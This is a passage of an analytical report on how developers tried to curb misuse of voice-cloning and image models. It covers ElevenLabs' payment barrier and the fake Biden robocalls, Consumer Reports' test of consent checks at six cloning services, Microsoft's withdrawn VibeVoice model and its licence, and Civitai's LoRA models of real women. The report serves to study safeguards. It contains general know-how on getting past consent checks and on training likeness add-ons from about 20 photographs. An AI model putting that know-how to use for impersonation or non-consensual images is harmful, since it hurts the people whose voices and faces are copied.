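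ElevenLabs said that requiring payment "won't always prevent abuse" but would make users less anonymous and force them to think twice. This is plausible for people who were cloning celebrities to amuse a forum. ElevenLabs was unusually well placed to test the idea because it said it could trace any clip to the user who made it. It could have counted the unauthorised voices in a random sample of clones from the week before the paywall and another from the month after, but it published no such comparison.

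A drop in celebrity clips on 4chan would have been harder to interpret, because ElevenLabs introduced payment and bans and promised a detection tool within days of each other. Forum users also tend to lose interest in a new tool anyway.

Abuse continued after the change, though how much is unknown. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used Without Consent in Sexually Explicit Content* (2023), an incident entry from October, links ElevenLabs to a sexually suggestive TikTok scene that used an actor's voice without her consent. Free substitutes also existed from the start. *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023), an Associated Press report from the February after the launch, describes how journalists used a free online model to imitate Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence within minutes. It concludes that paywalls on commercial tools were no obstacle.

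The closest thing to a published misuse rate came a year after the launch, when Staniszewski said that 99% of the use cases the company saw were "in a positive realm" (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*). He did not explain how anyone had measured this, or whether a "use case" meant a customer, a clip or a type of project. The size of the other 1% depends on the unit. ElevenLabs said its users had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months, and 1% of that would be more than a year of speech, enough for about a million half-minute messages.

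### The fake Biden call of January 2024

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a recorded telephone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to "save your vote for the November election". The FCC, the US communications regulator, counted 9,581 calls in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the most detailed account of the incident.

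Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and sent it on the Saturday morning to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician interested in AI. Carpenter returned two versions of the recording a little over an hour later, and Kramer's father paid him $150. Carpenter said in NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) that the work took less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

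Kramer then had a telemarketing company, Voice Broadcasting, place the calls. He had the caller ID show a number belonging to the family of a former state Democratic chair, who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name. Kramer later testified that he meant the calls as a warning about the dangers of AI.

ElevenLabs already had a rule against this kind of imitation. Shortly before the news broke, Staniszewski had said in an interview that the company would remove audio that impersonated people without permission. On its website, the company allowed clones of politicians only where listeners would clearly recognise a parody. In these descriptions, the rule mentions impersonation but not voter suppression, so it passes the rule test for the method but probably not for the aim.

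ElevenLabs required a credit card for voice cloning because it wanted users to be less anonymous. Carpenter paid, and the account was linked to Carpenter's main email address, so the requirement had that effect. It did not make Carpenter reconsider. The fee was also small compared with the reward, which was 150 times what the recording cost.

A stricter identity check would probably have changed little, because the account holder was not the person planning the deception. Carpenter had used AI to imitate Senator Lindsey Graham for Kramer on two earlier projects, and said he believed the campaigns had authorised all three projects. If that is true, he could have ticked a consent box in good faith. However, Carpenter had an obvious interest in saying so, and he said he had deleted his emails with Kramer at Kramer's request after the story broke.

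ElevenLabs could trace a clip to a customer, but only after someone established that the clip was made with its software. Bloomberg ran a recording of the call through the company's public detection tool, which gave a 2% likelihood that the voice was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Telephone lines discard much of the sound that such tools rely on.

Researchers at Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, removed noise and silence from the recording, cut it into 155 segments of a quarter of a second each, and compared these with samples from more than 100 speech systems. They concluded that ElevenLabs' software had almost certainly produced the recording. When Bloomberg ran Pindrop's cleaned version through the ElevenLabs tool, the score rose to 84%. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher, had also got a positive result from the tool using a separate copy, so the result seems to have depended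 heavily on the quality of the file.

ElevenLabs closed the account on 26 January, five days after the calls and three days after the vote. A year earlier, Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, had warned the Associated Press that even if a company can identify the creator of a clip, "the damage is done". A ban can still prevent further abuse from the same account, but Carpenter could have continued with a new account, another tool or another person's help.

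The public record does not show that ElevenLabs led investigators to Kramer. According to the FCC's order, the calls were traced through a series of telephone companies, each of which named its customer, until the last one named Kramer. The order cites Pindrop's analysis and Carpenter's interview with NBC for the claim that ElevenLabs' software made the voice. Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether ElevenLabs had given Carpenter's payment details to the state.

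Customer checks were also weak on the telephone side. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the network, vouched for the displayed number. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Lingo relied on its earlier research into its customer, Life Corporation, and on their 16-year relationship. But Life Corporation was passing on calls for Voice Broadcasting, which was acting for Kramer. The FCC still faulted Lingo for failing to use reasonable know-your-customer procedures, and held that better ones could have limited the scheme.

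### What the law did about it

Regulators, prosecutors and private plaintiffs all took action over the calls, with mixed results.

| Date | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | FCC against Lingo Telecom | Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and follow stricter customer checks |
| September 2024 | FCC against Kramer | $6 million penalty, which Kramer refuses to pay |
| June 2025 | State criminal trial of Kramer | Jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 charges |
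| November 2025 | Federal lawsuit by the League of Women Voters and three voters | Judge ordered Kramer to pay $22,500 and banned a repeat; Kramer refuses to pay |

In the criminal trial, Kramer faced 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Ramer, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that the defence argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary, that Biden was not a declared candidate in it, and that the message never gave Biden's name. Kramer admitted ordering the calls, so the acquittal does not mean that jurors doubted he had done so.

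Kramer never appeared in the civil case, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate found that each voter was entitled to $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under state election law, and recommended tripling the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The judge issued the order on 21 November 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). Four days later, Kramer told a reporter that he would not pay, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

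The FCC imposed the largest penalty, fining Kramer for displaying a false caller number. That offence does not depend on the call's content, so Kramer could have received the same fine if he had used a human impressionist instead of a cloned voice. The lawsuit named Kramer and three telephone companies as defendants, but not ElevenLabs. The case therefore brought voice-cloning companies a good deal of bad publicity but no direct legal consequences.

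The effect of the calls is also unclear. All three voters in the lawsuit recognised the voice as fake and voted anyway. But they had chosen to sue, so they may not be typical recipients.

In February 2024, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in telephone calls cover AI-generated ones. In August 2026, the advocacy group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let political callers use AI-generated voices in calls to mobile phones without prior consent. Consumer advocates objected, warning of deepfakes in recognisable voices (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). An FCC spokesperson said the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

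### Consumer Reports' test of six products

Most fraud victims are private people, and a service has no obvious reason to be suspicious of a private person's voice. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, examined whether six voice-cloning services would stop a customer from copying the voice of someone who had not agreed. The investigators took existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee and tried to clone the voice with each product (IT Brew, 2025).

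The table combines the results that IT Brew and NBC Miami reported with the sign-up requirements that Claburn described for The Register, a technology news site.

| Product | To open an account or make a clone | Consent check | How far it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $5 payment | Ticked box or similar statement | No technical obstacle |
| Speechify | Name and email address | Ticked box or similar statement | No technical obstacle |
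| PlayHT | Name and email address | Ticked box or similar statement | No technical obstacle |
| Lovo | Name and email address | Ticked box or similar statement | No technical obstacle |
| Resemble AI | $1 payment | Live recording of the voice | Investigators got past it easily |
| Descript | Name and email address | Recording of a set consent statement | Hardest to get past, but not secure |

A consent checkbox is only a rule that customers must click to accept. It may remind honest customers that consent matters, and it gives the company grounds to close an account later, but it cannot stop people who are willing to lie, as fraudsters are.

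Resemble AI required customers to record the voice in real time instead of uploading a file. This was meant to show that the speaker was present, but the investigators passed the check with existing audio. The check tested only when the sound reached the microphone, so it could not confirm that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "implemented robust safeguards" against deepfakes, but that claim does not fit the investigators' result.

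Descript's check was better because it required the speaker to read out a consent statement. A fraudster may find many clips of a young man online, but probably none of him reading that statement. NBC Miami calls the check somewhat effective and difficult to falsify without another cloning service, while IT Brew reports that Consumer Reports thought it easy to bypass. Both can be right, because the check is strong only if no other service will imitate the same person, and four of the other five products would do so once the user ticked a box. Staniszewski had described a similar problem in 2023.

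The disagreement also explains why the headlines varied. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* says four companies failed to take basic steps, whereas NBC added Resemble AI and counted five with safeguards that were easy to bypass.

The results show that identifying customers and checking consent are separate controls. ElevenLabs got some information about its customers by charging them, but took their word about consent. Descript had the best consent check but asked for almost no personal information, so a customer who got past the check would have been harder to trace than one who lied to ElevenLabs.

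The test shows only what a determined customer could do with one employee's voice in early 2025, and any of the six companies may have changed its product since. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, which summarises the full paper, notes that some companies did not respond to the investigators. The test also did not measure how many customers lie. A service that only requires a ticked box could have a low misuse rate if nearly all its users were audiobook narrators, and a good consent check could still leave a service with the most persistent fraudsters.

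According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), Consumer Reports recommended that companies require a unique spoken consent statement and watermark generated audio with signals that software can later detect. Consumer Reports also argued that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection law.

### ElevenLabs' present safeguards

ElevenLabs now lists far more controls than it had in 2023. According to ElevenLabs' *Safety*, the company vets customers at sign-up, tests its models for weaknesses before release, and blocks the cloning of celebrities and other "high risk" voices. It uses software and human reviewers to look for violations, bans serious or persistent offenders, and refers illegal activity to the police. It also offers a detection tool and supports a technical standard for recording where media came from.

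ElevenLabs has also made its rules more specific. Plushcap, which summarises corporate blog posts, describes a revised ElevenLabs policy that forbids political campaigning, impersonating candidates and voter suppression. The same post describes "No-Go Voices", a block on generating the voices of political figures. If it works, this kind of block addresses the company's two best-known scandals, the 4chan clips and the Biden call, because both used famous voices.

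A list of blocked voices protects private people much less, because a company can list politicians and actors but not everyone a fraudster might impersonate to a relative. For private voices, the relevant control is a check that the speaker consents. According to its safety page, ElevenLabs requires "technological verification" for Professional Voice Cloning, but the page mentions no such requirement for the company's quicker cloning tool. A fraudster with a short clip from social media has little use for the professional version, so its stronger check would do little to prevent fraud if the quicker tool still relies on a ticked box, as it did in the 2025 test.

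Sign-up vetting and monitoring may make up for some of this. A reviewer or a classifier could notice a script in which a tearful grandson asks for bail money, even if the voice isn't a famous person's. On its safety page, the company says it aims to "maximize friction for bad actors" and admits that its safeguards sometimes miss abuse and sometimes block legitimate users. Outsiders can't judge how often vetting and monitoring catch such scripts, because the page gives no rate for either error and no figures for blocked clones, banned accounts, wrongful bans or the accuracy of the detection tool.

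ElevenLabs has published one related number, saying that it received five government requests for information in 2025. It added this to its safety policy in June 2026, according to *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. ElevenLabs says that millions of people use its technology. The number of requests could be low because criminals seldom use ElevenLabs, because the police seldom learn which product made a voice, or because they pursue suspects through banks and telephone companies instead. The Biden case suggests that the last two explanations are at least realistic, since investigators there had a famous victim, outside forensic help and a telephone trail.

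### Why fraud losses cannot be tied to a product

Americans lost nearly $3 billion to "imposter scams" in 2023, according to Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025). An imposter scam is any fraud in which the criminal pretends to be someone else, such as a relative, an official or a company. The figure gives a sense of scale, but it is three years old and doesn't reflect the effect of more recent tools or safeguards.

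Even a current total for imposter scam losses would not measure voice cloning, because these scams also include fake emails, text messages and calls in an ordinary human voice. Criminals were phoning grandparents with invented emergencies long before AI could help them, and NBC Miami notes that there is little research on how often such callers use AI. If cloned voices accounted for 1% of the 2023 losses, they cost victims about $30 million. A 10% share would be about $300 million, and no published evidence favours either estimate over the other.

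In 2023, Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel that he had answered a call from what sounded like his son. The caller was in tears and said he was in jail after a car accident that had injured a pregnant woman. A man posing as the son's lawyer then told Schildhorn to wire money. The real son called before Schildhorn could pay.

Schildhorn lost no money, so the attempt would not appear in a total of losses. Had he paid, the loss would have been counted as an imposter scam whether the voice came from ElevenLabs, a free program or a good mimic. He could not have told these apart by ear, and victims of such calls rarely have a recording for an expert to examine. Even a recording may not reveal the source, since the 2% score for the Biden call shows how easily a telephone line can prevent a company's detection tool from recognising the company's own audio.

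National fraud totals cannot show whether a particular safeguard worked. If ElevenLabs had eliminated all fraud on its service in 2024, the national total could still have risen because of email scams or other cloning tools.

### Whom a small fee deters

One argument for payment barriers is that most people who clone a celebrity's voice for a joke gain very little from it, so even a small charge may be more than the joke is worth to them. Users who enter a card number also know that the company could find them. The 4chan episode is consistent with this argument, since ElevenLabs attributed the malicious clips to free anonymous accounts.

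That attribution is weaker evidence than it appears. If nearly all of the company's users had free accounts in its first week, nearly all of the people who misused the tool would have too, even if paying customers were just as likely to misuse it.

One argument against payment barriers is that the fees are tiny compared with what fraud brings in. If a successful scam brings in $9,000, a $5 clone covers its own cost even if only one attempt in 1,800 works. The fraudster has other expenses, but the price of the clone is unlikely to be the one that matters. A criminal may also pay with a stolen card, which makes the risk of being identified much less of a deterrent. In the Biden case, the organiser paid someone else to make the recording.

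Fraudsters can also switch to tools without any barrier. In 2023, the security company Recorded Future found that criminals had begun selling their own voice-cloning services on the messaging app Telegram. Free voice models that people can download and run themselves, such as Microsoft's VibeVoice, have since added to the supply. No study has measured how many abusers switched from ElevenLabs to such tools after it began charging.

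The two arguments are compatible because they concern different people. Suppose a service has 1,000 abusers, of whom 900 are pranksters and 100 are fraudsters, and a fee drives away 80% of the pranksters and 5% of the fraudsters. The number of abusers falls to 275, a drop of more than 70% that the company could truthfully report as a great success, but fraud losses fall by only about 5% if the remaining fraudsters carry on as before.

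These numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably close to what happened. Requiring payment plausibly removed a good deal of casual abuse from ElevenLabs in 2023, but there is little reason to think it stopped many people who expected to make money. Honest users also lost free cloning because of what others had done with it. ElevenLabs' own examples of good uses include restoring the voices of people who have lost their speech to illness or accident, for whom a clone is more than a convenience.

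A consent check like Descript's has a better chance of stopping fraudsters. It requires a recording that the victim has probably never made, and that requirement is equally hard to meet however much money a fraudster expects to make. How much the check protects victims depends on how many rival services require the same kind of recording, and in March 2025 most of the six services that Consumer Reports tested did not.

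## VibeVoice: an open voice model withdrawn by Microsoft

VibeVoice is a family of free, open-weight speech models from Microsoft. A developer can enforce a consent check only on a service it runs, and people can run VibeVoice on their own computers without one. The case is unusual because Microsoft itself announced that people were using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose.

Microsoft published the first VibeVoice models on 25 August 2025. The model turns a user's script into a podcast-style spoken conversation of up to 90 minutes between as many as four speakers. According to the *VibeVoice Technical Report*, this length is possible because the model represents each second of speech with only 7.5 frames. Ninety minutes therefore takes about 40,500 frames, which fits within the roughly 64,000 units that the model can handle at once. The model can also imitate a voice from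 a recorded sample.

### The notice of 5 September

Eleven days after the release, Microsoft posted a notice on the project's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, saying it had found instances of the tool being "used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). The notice originally ended with Microsoft saying it had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", according to a copy of the project kept by the GitHub user ivanrdg (*VibeVoice*). In the current version, Microsoft says only that it has removed the text-to-speech code. Microsoft could hardly have met the original condition, because no developer can be confident about what strangers do with a model they have already downloaded.

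Microsoft did not say in the notice what the users had done, how many instances it had found or how it had found them. It also did not say whether anyone had been harmed or whether any cases involved a cloned voice.

The phrase "inconsistent with the stated intent" covers many kinds of use because the stated intent was so narrow. The *VibeVoice* model card limits the model to research on highly realistic audio dialogue. A criminal who cloned a voice for a ransom call would have departed from that purpose, but so would a hobbyist who harmlessly published a podcast with invented speakers.

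### What the model card ruled out

On the same card, Microsoft listed the uses it considered out of scope. The first was impersonating a real person without "explicit, recorded consent", for example for satire, advertising, ransom, social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) or getting past voice-based security checks. The list also included fake recordings of real events and live voice-changing on telephone or video calls. The remaining items were technical limits, such as music and languages other than English and Chinese.

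If the instances involved impersonation, Microsoft's list easily passes the rule test, because it named the abuse and several of the motives in advance. The stated purpose, research on long dialogues, is a weaker predictor. It gives some warning that people will make realistic speech, but it concerns 90-minute conversations between four voices, and a fraudster needs only half a minute of one voice.

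A reasonable guess is that Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice because people used it for impersonation or faked recordings, since it seems unlikely that the company would take down a popular project over attempts to generate French speech. There is no public confirmation of this, and incident records might not settle the matter because reports of voice fraud rarely identify the tool.

According to the model card, Microsoft embedded an audible disclaimer in every generated file, added an inaudible watermark, and logged requests to detect patterns of abuse and publish quarterly statistics. The disclaimer would ruin a ransom call if it stayed in the recording, but a user who runs the model at home can change the surrounding software or edit the audio afterwards. The watermark helps only if someone suspects a recording and checks it. Logging presumably covered only requests to a service that Microsoft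 ran, such as an online demonstration.

None of the three precautions checked whether speakers had agreed to have their voices cloned. Microsoft had identified unauthorised impersonation as a risk and told users not to do it, but nothing in the release would stop a determined person.

### What stayed available

Microsoft itself withdrew only part of VibeVoice. It disabled the larger of the two original models, usually known as VibeVoice-7B, and removed the code for running both, but left the smaller model's files online. Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, was still live in August 2026, and its GitHub page links to it.

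A model's files are of little use without code to run them, but removing the code created only a small obstacle because volunteers had posted a backup by 4 September, the day before the notice. AEmotion Studio later gathered the whole model family in its *VibeVoice* mirror and restored the missing code from a community version. Another volunteer, Eric Bezzam, contributed *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, a version of the withdrawn larger model adapted to a widely used software library.

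People could also use VibeVoice without installing it. *VibeVoice-demo*, a public demo by broadfield-dev, was still running in April 2026, about seven months after someone posted there that Microsoft had removed the project.

The available figures give only a rough idea of how far the copies spread:

| Figure | Count | Why it does not measure use of the withdrawn code |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face that cite the technical report | 85 in August 2026 | Includes Microsoft's own later models |
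| Copies ("forks") of the GitHub project | About 4,600 by spring 2026 | Includes copies made after Microsoft removed the code |
| Monthly downloads of one re-upload of VibeVoice-7B | 3 | Covers one copy of another user's copy |

The fork count comes from Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects. The three downloads do not show that interest had died, since the same files were available from other accounts that may have had many more downloads.

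Nobody has measured misuse of VibeVoice before and after the withdrawal. The withdrawal may have put off casual users who would have followed Microsoft's instructions but not searched for a replacement. People who had already downloaded the model still had it, and anyone else could find an identical copy on another web page with a search, so abusers did not have to switch to a different tool, as they do in most cases of displacement.

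### Whether a stricter licence would have helped

The copies appear to be lawful because Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material if they keep the copyright notice. One person who re-uploaded the larger model, as *VibeVoice 7B*, invited any rights holder who disagreed with this reading of the licence to file a copyright complaint with Hugging Face.

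The licence also weakened the model card's restrictions. Microsoft wrote on the card that the release was "not intended or licensed for" impersonation without consent, but the MIT licence contains no such restriction. The card also rules out any use that the MIT licence prohibits, which has no effect because the licence prohibits no uses.

Microsoft could have chosen a licence with behavioural-use clauses, which let people use and share a model only if they don't use it for listed purposes. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed such clauses so that developers could legally enforce responsible use. The best-known family of these licences is the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. One type forbids synthesising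 a real person's voice without prior informed consent, which is almost exactly what Microsoft wrote on its model card.

The clauses are meant to bind each successive user of the model. If a developer releases a voice model under such a licence, a company that adapts it must attach the same restrictions to its own version, and so must an app maker who builds on the company's version. Under OpenRAIL licences, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a prohibited use revokes the licence. The developer could then, in theory, sue for copyright infringement.

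Many developers have adopted these licences, though their share seems to have peaked. McDuff and colleagues found RAIL licences on 1% of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700 models) in January 2024. A follow-up by McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), put the share at 12.1%, against 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. By then almost 650,000 models had a licence, so 12.1% is about 79,000, nearly double the January 2024 number. More than a million other models had no licence.

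#### Where the restrictions get lost

Adopting use-restricting licences matters little if developers who build on the models drop the terms, and they usually do. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of popular Hugging Face models with those of Python programs on GitHub whose code was confirmed to load them. Where the model's licence restricted use, only 0.4% of the programs kept a licence of that kind.

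By their criteria, 35.5% of the links they could assess (128,568 of 362,424) broke the model's licence. In 85% of those violations, a program under a permissive licence such as MIT used a model with restrictions. The total depends heavily on the criteria. A European Commission licensing tool that doesn't account for AI-specific terms flagged only 3.2% of links. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) similarly found that when adapted versions of Google's Gemma changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's restrictions.

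These licensing errors don't show that anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. Jewitt and colleagues think many developers treat models like ordinary software libraries, and calculate that a different choice of licence would fix 86% of the conflicts between models and programs. But the person at the end of such a chain may never see the rule against cloning someone's voice, let alone agree to it.

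#### Whether anyone enforces the clauses

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no model developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction over such terms. The only enforcement they found was the suspension of some accounts, which does not stop people from using a model they run at home. They considered open image generators a perfect test case, because the licences almost universally rule out non-consensual sexual images and many people made such images anyway, yet the developers sued none of them. San Francisco's City Attorney sued website operators who misused open models, but under state business law rather than the licences.

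Cost may be part of the explanation, though Henderson and Lemley note that some of these developers are among the world's largest companies. They think the weakness of the legal claim is the greater problem. A copyright licence has force because copying would otherwise be unlawful. If copyright doesn't cover a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), nobody needs permission to copy them, so losing it is no threat. A developer could argue breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it, and some US courts refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying that copyright law allows.

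Detection is just as difficult. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Software can detect a restricted model in a program, but it can't tell whether the program's users are narrating textbooks or imitating someone's daughter. McDuff and colleagues also note that no court had tested the clauses.

Even so, *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) suggests that licence restrictions may keep companies from using a model outside its intended scope, but that they work better as statements of norms than as binding contracts. Hosting sites can also act without a court. Hugging Face's content policy restricts material that violates an applicable licence, so a developer could ask the site to remove a copy if someone had stripped out the restrictions.

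Even an OpenRAIL licence would have helped Microsoft only a little. These licences let anyone redistribute a model as long as the restrictions stay attached, so a volunteer who re-uploaded VibeVoice with its terms intact would have broken no rule. A stricter licence would have given Microsoft better grounds to pursue an identifiable business that cloned voices without consent, but it would probably have made no difference to a fraudster, who is already breaking the criminal law.

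### Fixed voices and gated cloning

Microsoft relied more on technical limits and access controls in its later voice models.

| Model | Voices available | Access | Main obstacle to an unauthorised clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-1.5B (August 2025) | Any voice in a recorded sample | Download | The rule on the model card |
| VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B (December 2025) | A set that Microsoft supplies | Download | No supplied means of adding a voice |
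| MAI-Voice-2 (June 2026) | Licensed voices, or a customer's own choice after approval | Hosted by Microsoft | Application review and a recorded consent statement |

VibeVoice-Realtime begins speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. Microsoft supplied its voices in preprocessed form, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks", and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. This technical restriction is built into the download, so it doesn't depend on the user's honesty. It makes imitating a specific person, such as someone's grandson, much harder, but a caller posing as a bank clerk the victim doesn't know could use one of the standard voices. According to *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, a copy of the model's card, the ban on impersonation without recorded consent still applies.

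Microsoft brought voice cloning back in a hosted product. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) advertises the model for customer support, audiobooks, games, education and accessibility, and recommends a sample of 5 to 60 seconds for a custom voice. Any customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can use the ready-made voices. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), customers must apply for access to voice cloning. If Microsoft approves, the customer uploads the voice sample and a recorded consent statement from the speaker, and can then generate speech.

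This combines two controls that most of the services in Consumer Reports' test lacked. Microsoft reviews the customer and requires evidence of the speaker's consent. The price is a much weaker barrier, since a half-minute message of about 450 characters costs one cent at $22 per million characters.

Microsoft AI claims that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible" with the product, but it has not supported this with figures on rejected applications, forged consent recordings or misuse by approved customers. The model card doesn't explain how Microsoft checks that the voice in the consent statement matches the sample. Consumer Reports found that a similar requirement at Descript was hard to get past but not secure, so Microsoft's claim is probably too strong.

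On the product page for *MAI Voice 2.1*, a later version, Microsoft AI invites customers to "capture any voice from a short reference clip", but also promises that only authorised, consented voices can be used.

Applicants Microsoft rejects can still download VibeVoice-1.5B from the company's own page and get the missing code from volunteers. The review's protection of potential victims therefore depends partly on whether the older model is good enough for fraud. In Microsoft's test of MAI Voice 2.1 and its faster variant, 50.3% of listeners rated the synthetic speech at least as human-like as real recordings. A fraudster may not need that quality to deceive a frightened relative over a poor telephone line.

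## Civitai: sharing image models of real people

Microsoft disabled VibeVoice after it had been public for eleven days. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that turns written descriptions into images, has been public since 2022, so people have had time to make and share thousands of adapted versions. Many of these produce images of one particular real person, and Civitai, a website for sharing image models, became the main place to find them. Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, so the case can be used to test what removal achieves once copies are in circulation.

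### What Stable Diffusion was for

On the model card for the first version, the developers wrote that Stable Diffusion was for research only. Their examples included studying the model's limits and biases, making artworks, and building educational or creative tools. They also listed misuses, including demeaning images, disinformation and impersonating people without their consent. They took this list from the model card for DALL-E Mini, an earlier image generator.

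The list's item on sexual content required the consent of people who might see an image but did not mention the person depicted. Someone who made a nude image of a colleague and kept it to himself would not have violated that item, though he would arguably have violated the one on impersonation. The card therefore passes the rule test for imitating real people, but only indirectly for non-consensual sexual images. The stated purposes pass the task test, since making art and making a fake nude both involve generating a picture from a description, but they fail the purpose test.

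Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, prohibited all sexually explicit output from 31 July 2025. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove the company's core models from its online image generator. The rule came almost three years after Stable Diffusion's first release, and Stability AI had no way to enforce it on people who ran the model at home.

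### How a LoRA adds a face

Stable Diffusion on its own is not very good at depicting a named person. A user can correct this by training the model further on photographs of that person, but retraining the whole model takes a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less computing power and produces a small add-on file.

An image model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose that one of them, *W*, has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Full retraining could change all million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns two thin matrices instead, for example *B* with 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Their product is the same size as *W*, so the program can add it on:

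adapted matrix = *W* + *BA*

The two thin matrices hold 16,000 numbers, 1.6% of the original million. Training adjusts these numbers until the model reproduces the face in the photographs, often when prompted with a trigger word. Anyone who has the original model can then load the add-on and generate that person in any scene.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that many uploaders had used as few as 20 photographs to make their models. One online tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on an expensive consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

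Users can also load several LoRAs together. One may supply an actor's face and another a sexual pose, so neither file alone is a sexual image of a real person. The technology news site 404 Media reports in *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* that it saw non-consensual images that these models made possible, both on Civitai and elsewhere.

Civitai's rules did not deal with this combination. Before the ban, the site prohibited portraying real people in "any mature or suggestive context" and let them ask for their likeness to be removed. But as Hawkins and colleagues point out, the prohibition applied to pictures on the site. An uploader could share a model of an actor as long as the sample images were not explicit. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai also blocked prompts in its own generator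 that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. That filter did not affect model files that people downloaded.

### How many models, and of whom

Hawkins and colleagues collected records of every Civitai model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads. Four in five were LoRAs. Users uploaded almost 2,400 of the models in the final month of that period.

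The researchers then looked up the subjects of the 100 most downloaded models. Ninety-seven depicted a woman, one a man and two a mixed group.

| Subject's occupation | Models in the top 100 | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television | 46 | 585,740 |
| Music | 25 | 427,616 |
| Adult sexual content | 14 | 184,266 |
| Internet personality | 13 | 144,416 |
| Mixed groups | 2 | 90,355 |

Not everyone with the "Celebrity" tag was famous. One woman or man on the list of 34,439 had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

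For a closer check, the team hand-labelled 15,349 reasonably popular versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight image model, from Civitai and Hugging Face. About 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions imitated an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. Civitai hosted nine in ten of the versions that imitated people, and Hugging Face hosted only 197.

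*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reached almost the same total by a different method. In January 2025, Civitai hosted 221,304 LoRAs and similar add-ons. Of these, 33,804 (15.27%) carried the site's own "person of interest" flag, which marks models of real people.

Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file titles and used three language models to identify each person. They kept an answer only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The method can only recognise people with a public record, so it doesn't measure how many private individuals were among the rest.

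Both studies counted tools, not the images people made with them, so neither the 15.27% nor the download total is a misuse rate. The same model of an actor could be used to make one harmless poster or a thousand sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, but none of the model cards they examined mentioned the subject's consent.

Uploaders' labels only partly indicate a model's purpose. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the celebrity models, but "nude" on 0.2%. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that uploaders may have hidden a model's sexual purpose to comply with Civitai's terms, which would make stated uses a particularly poor guide to misuse here.

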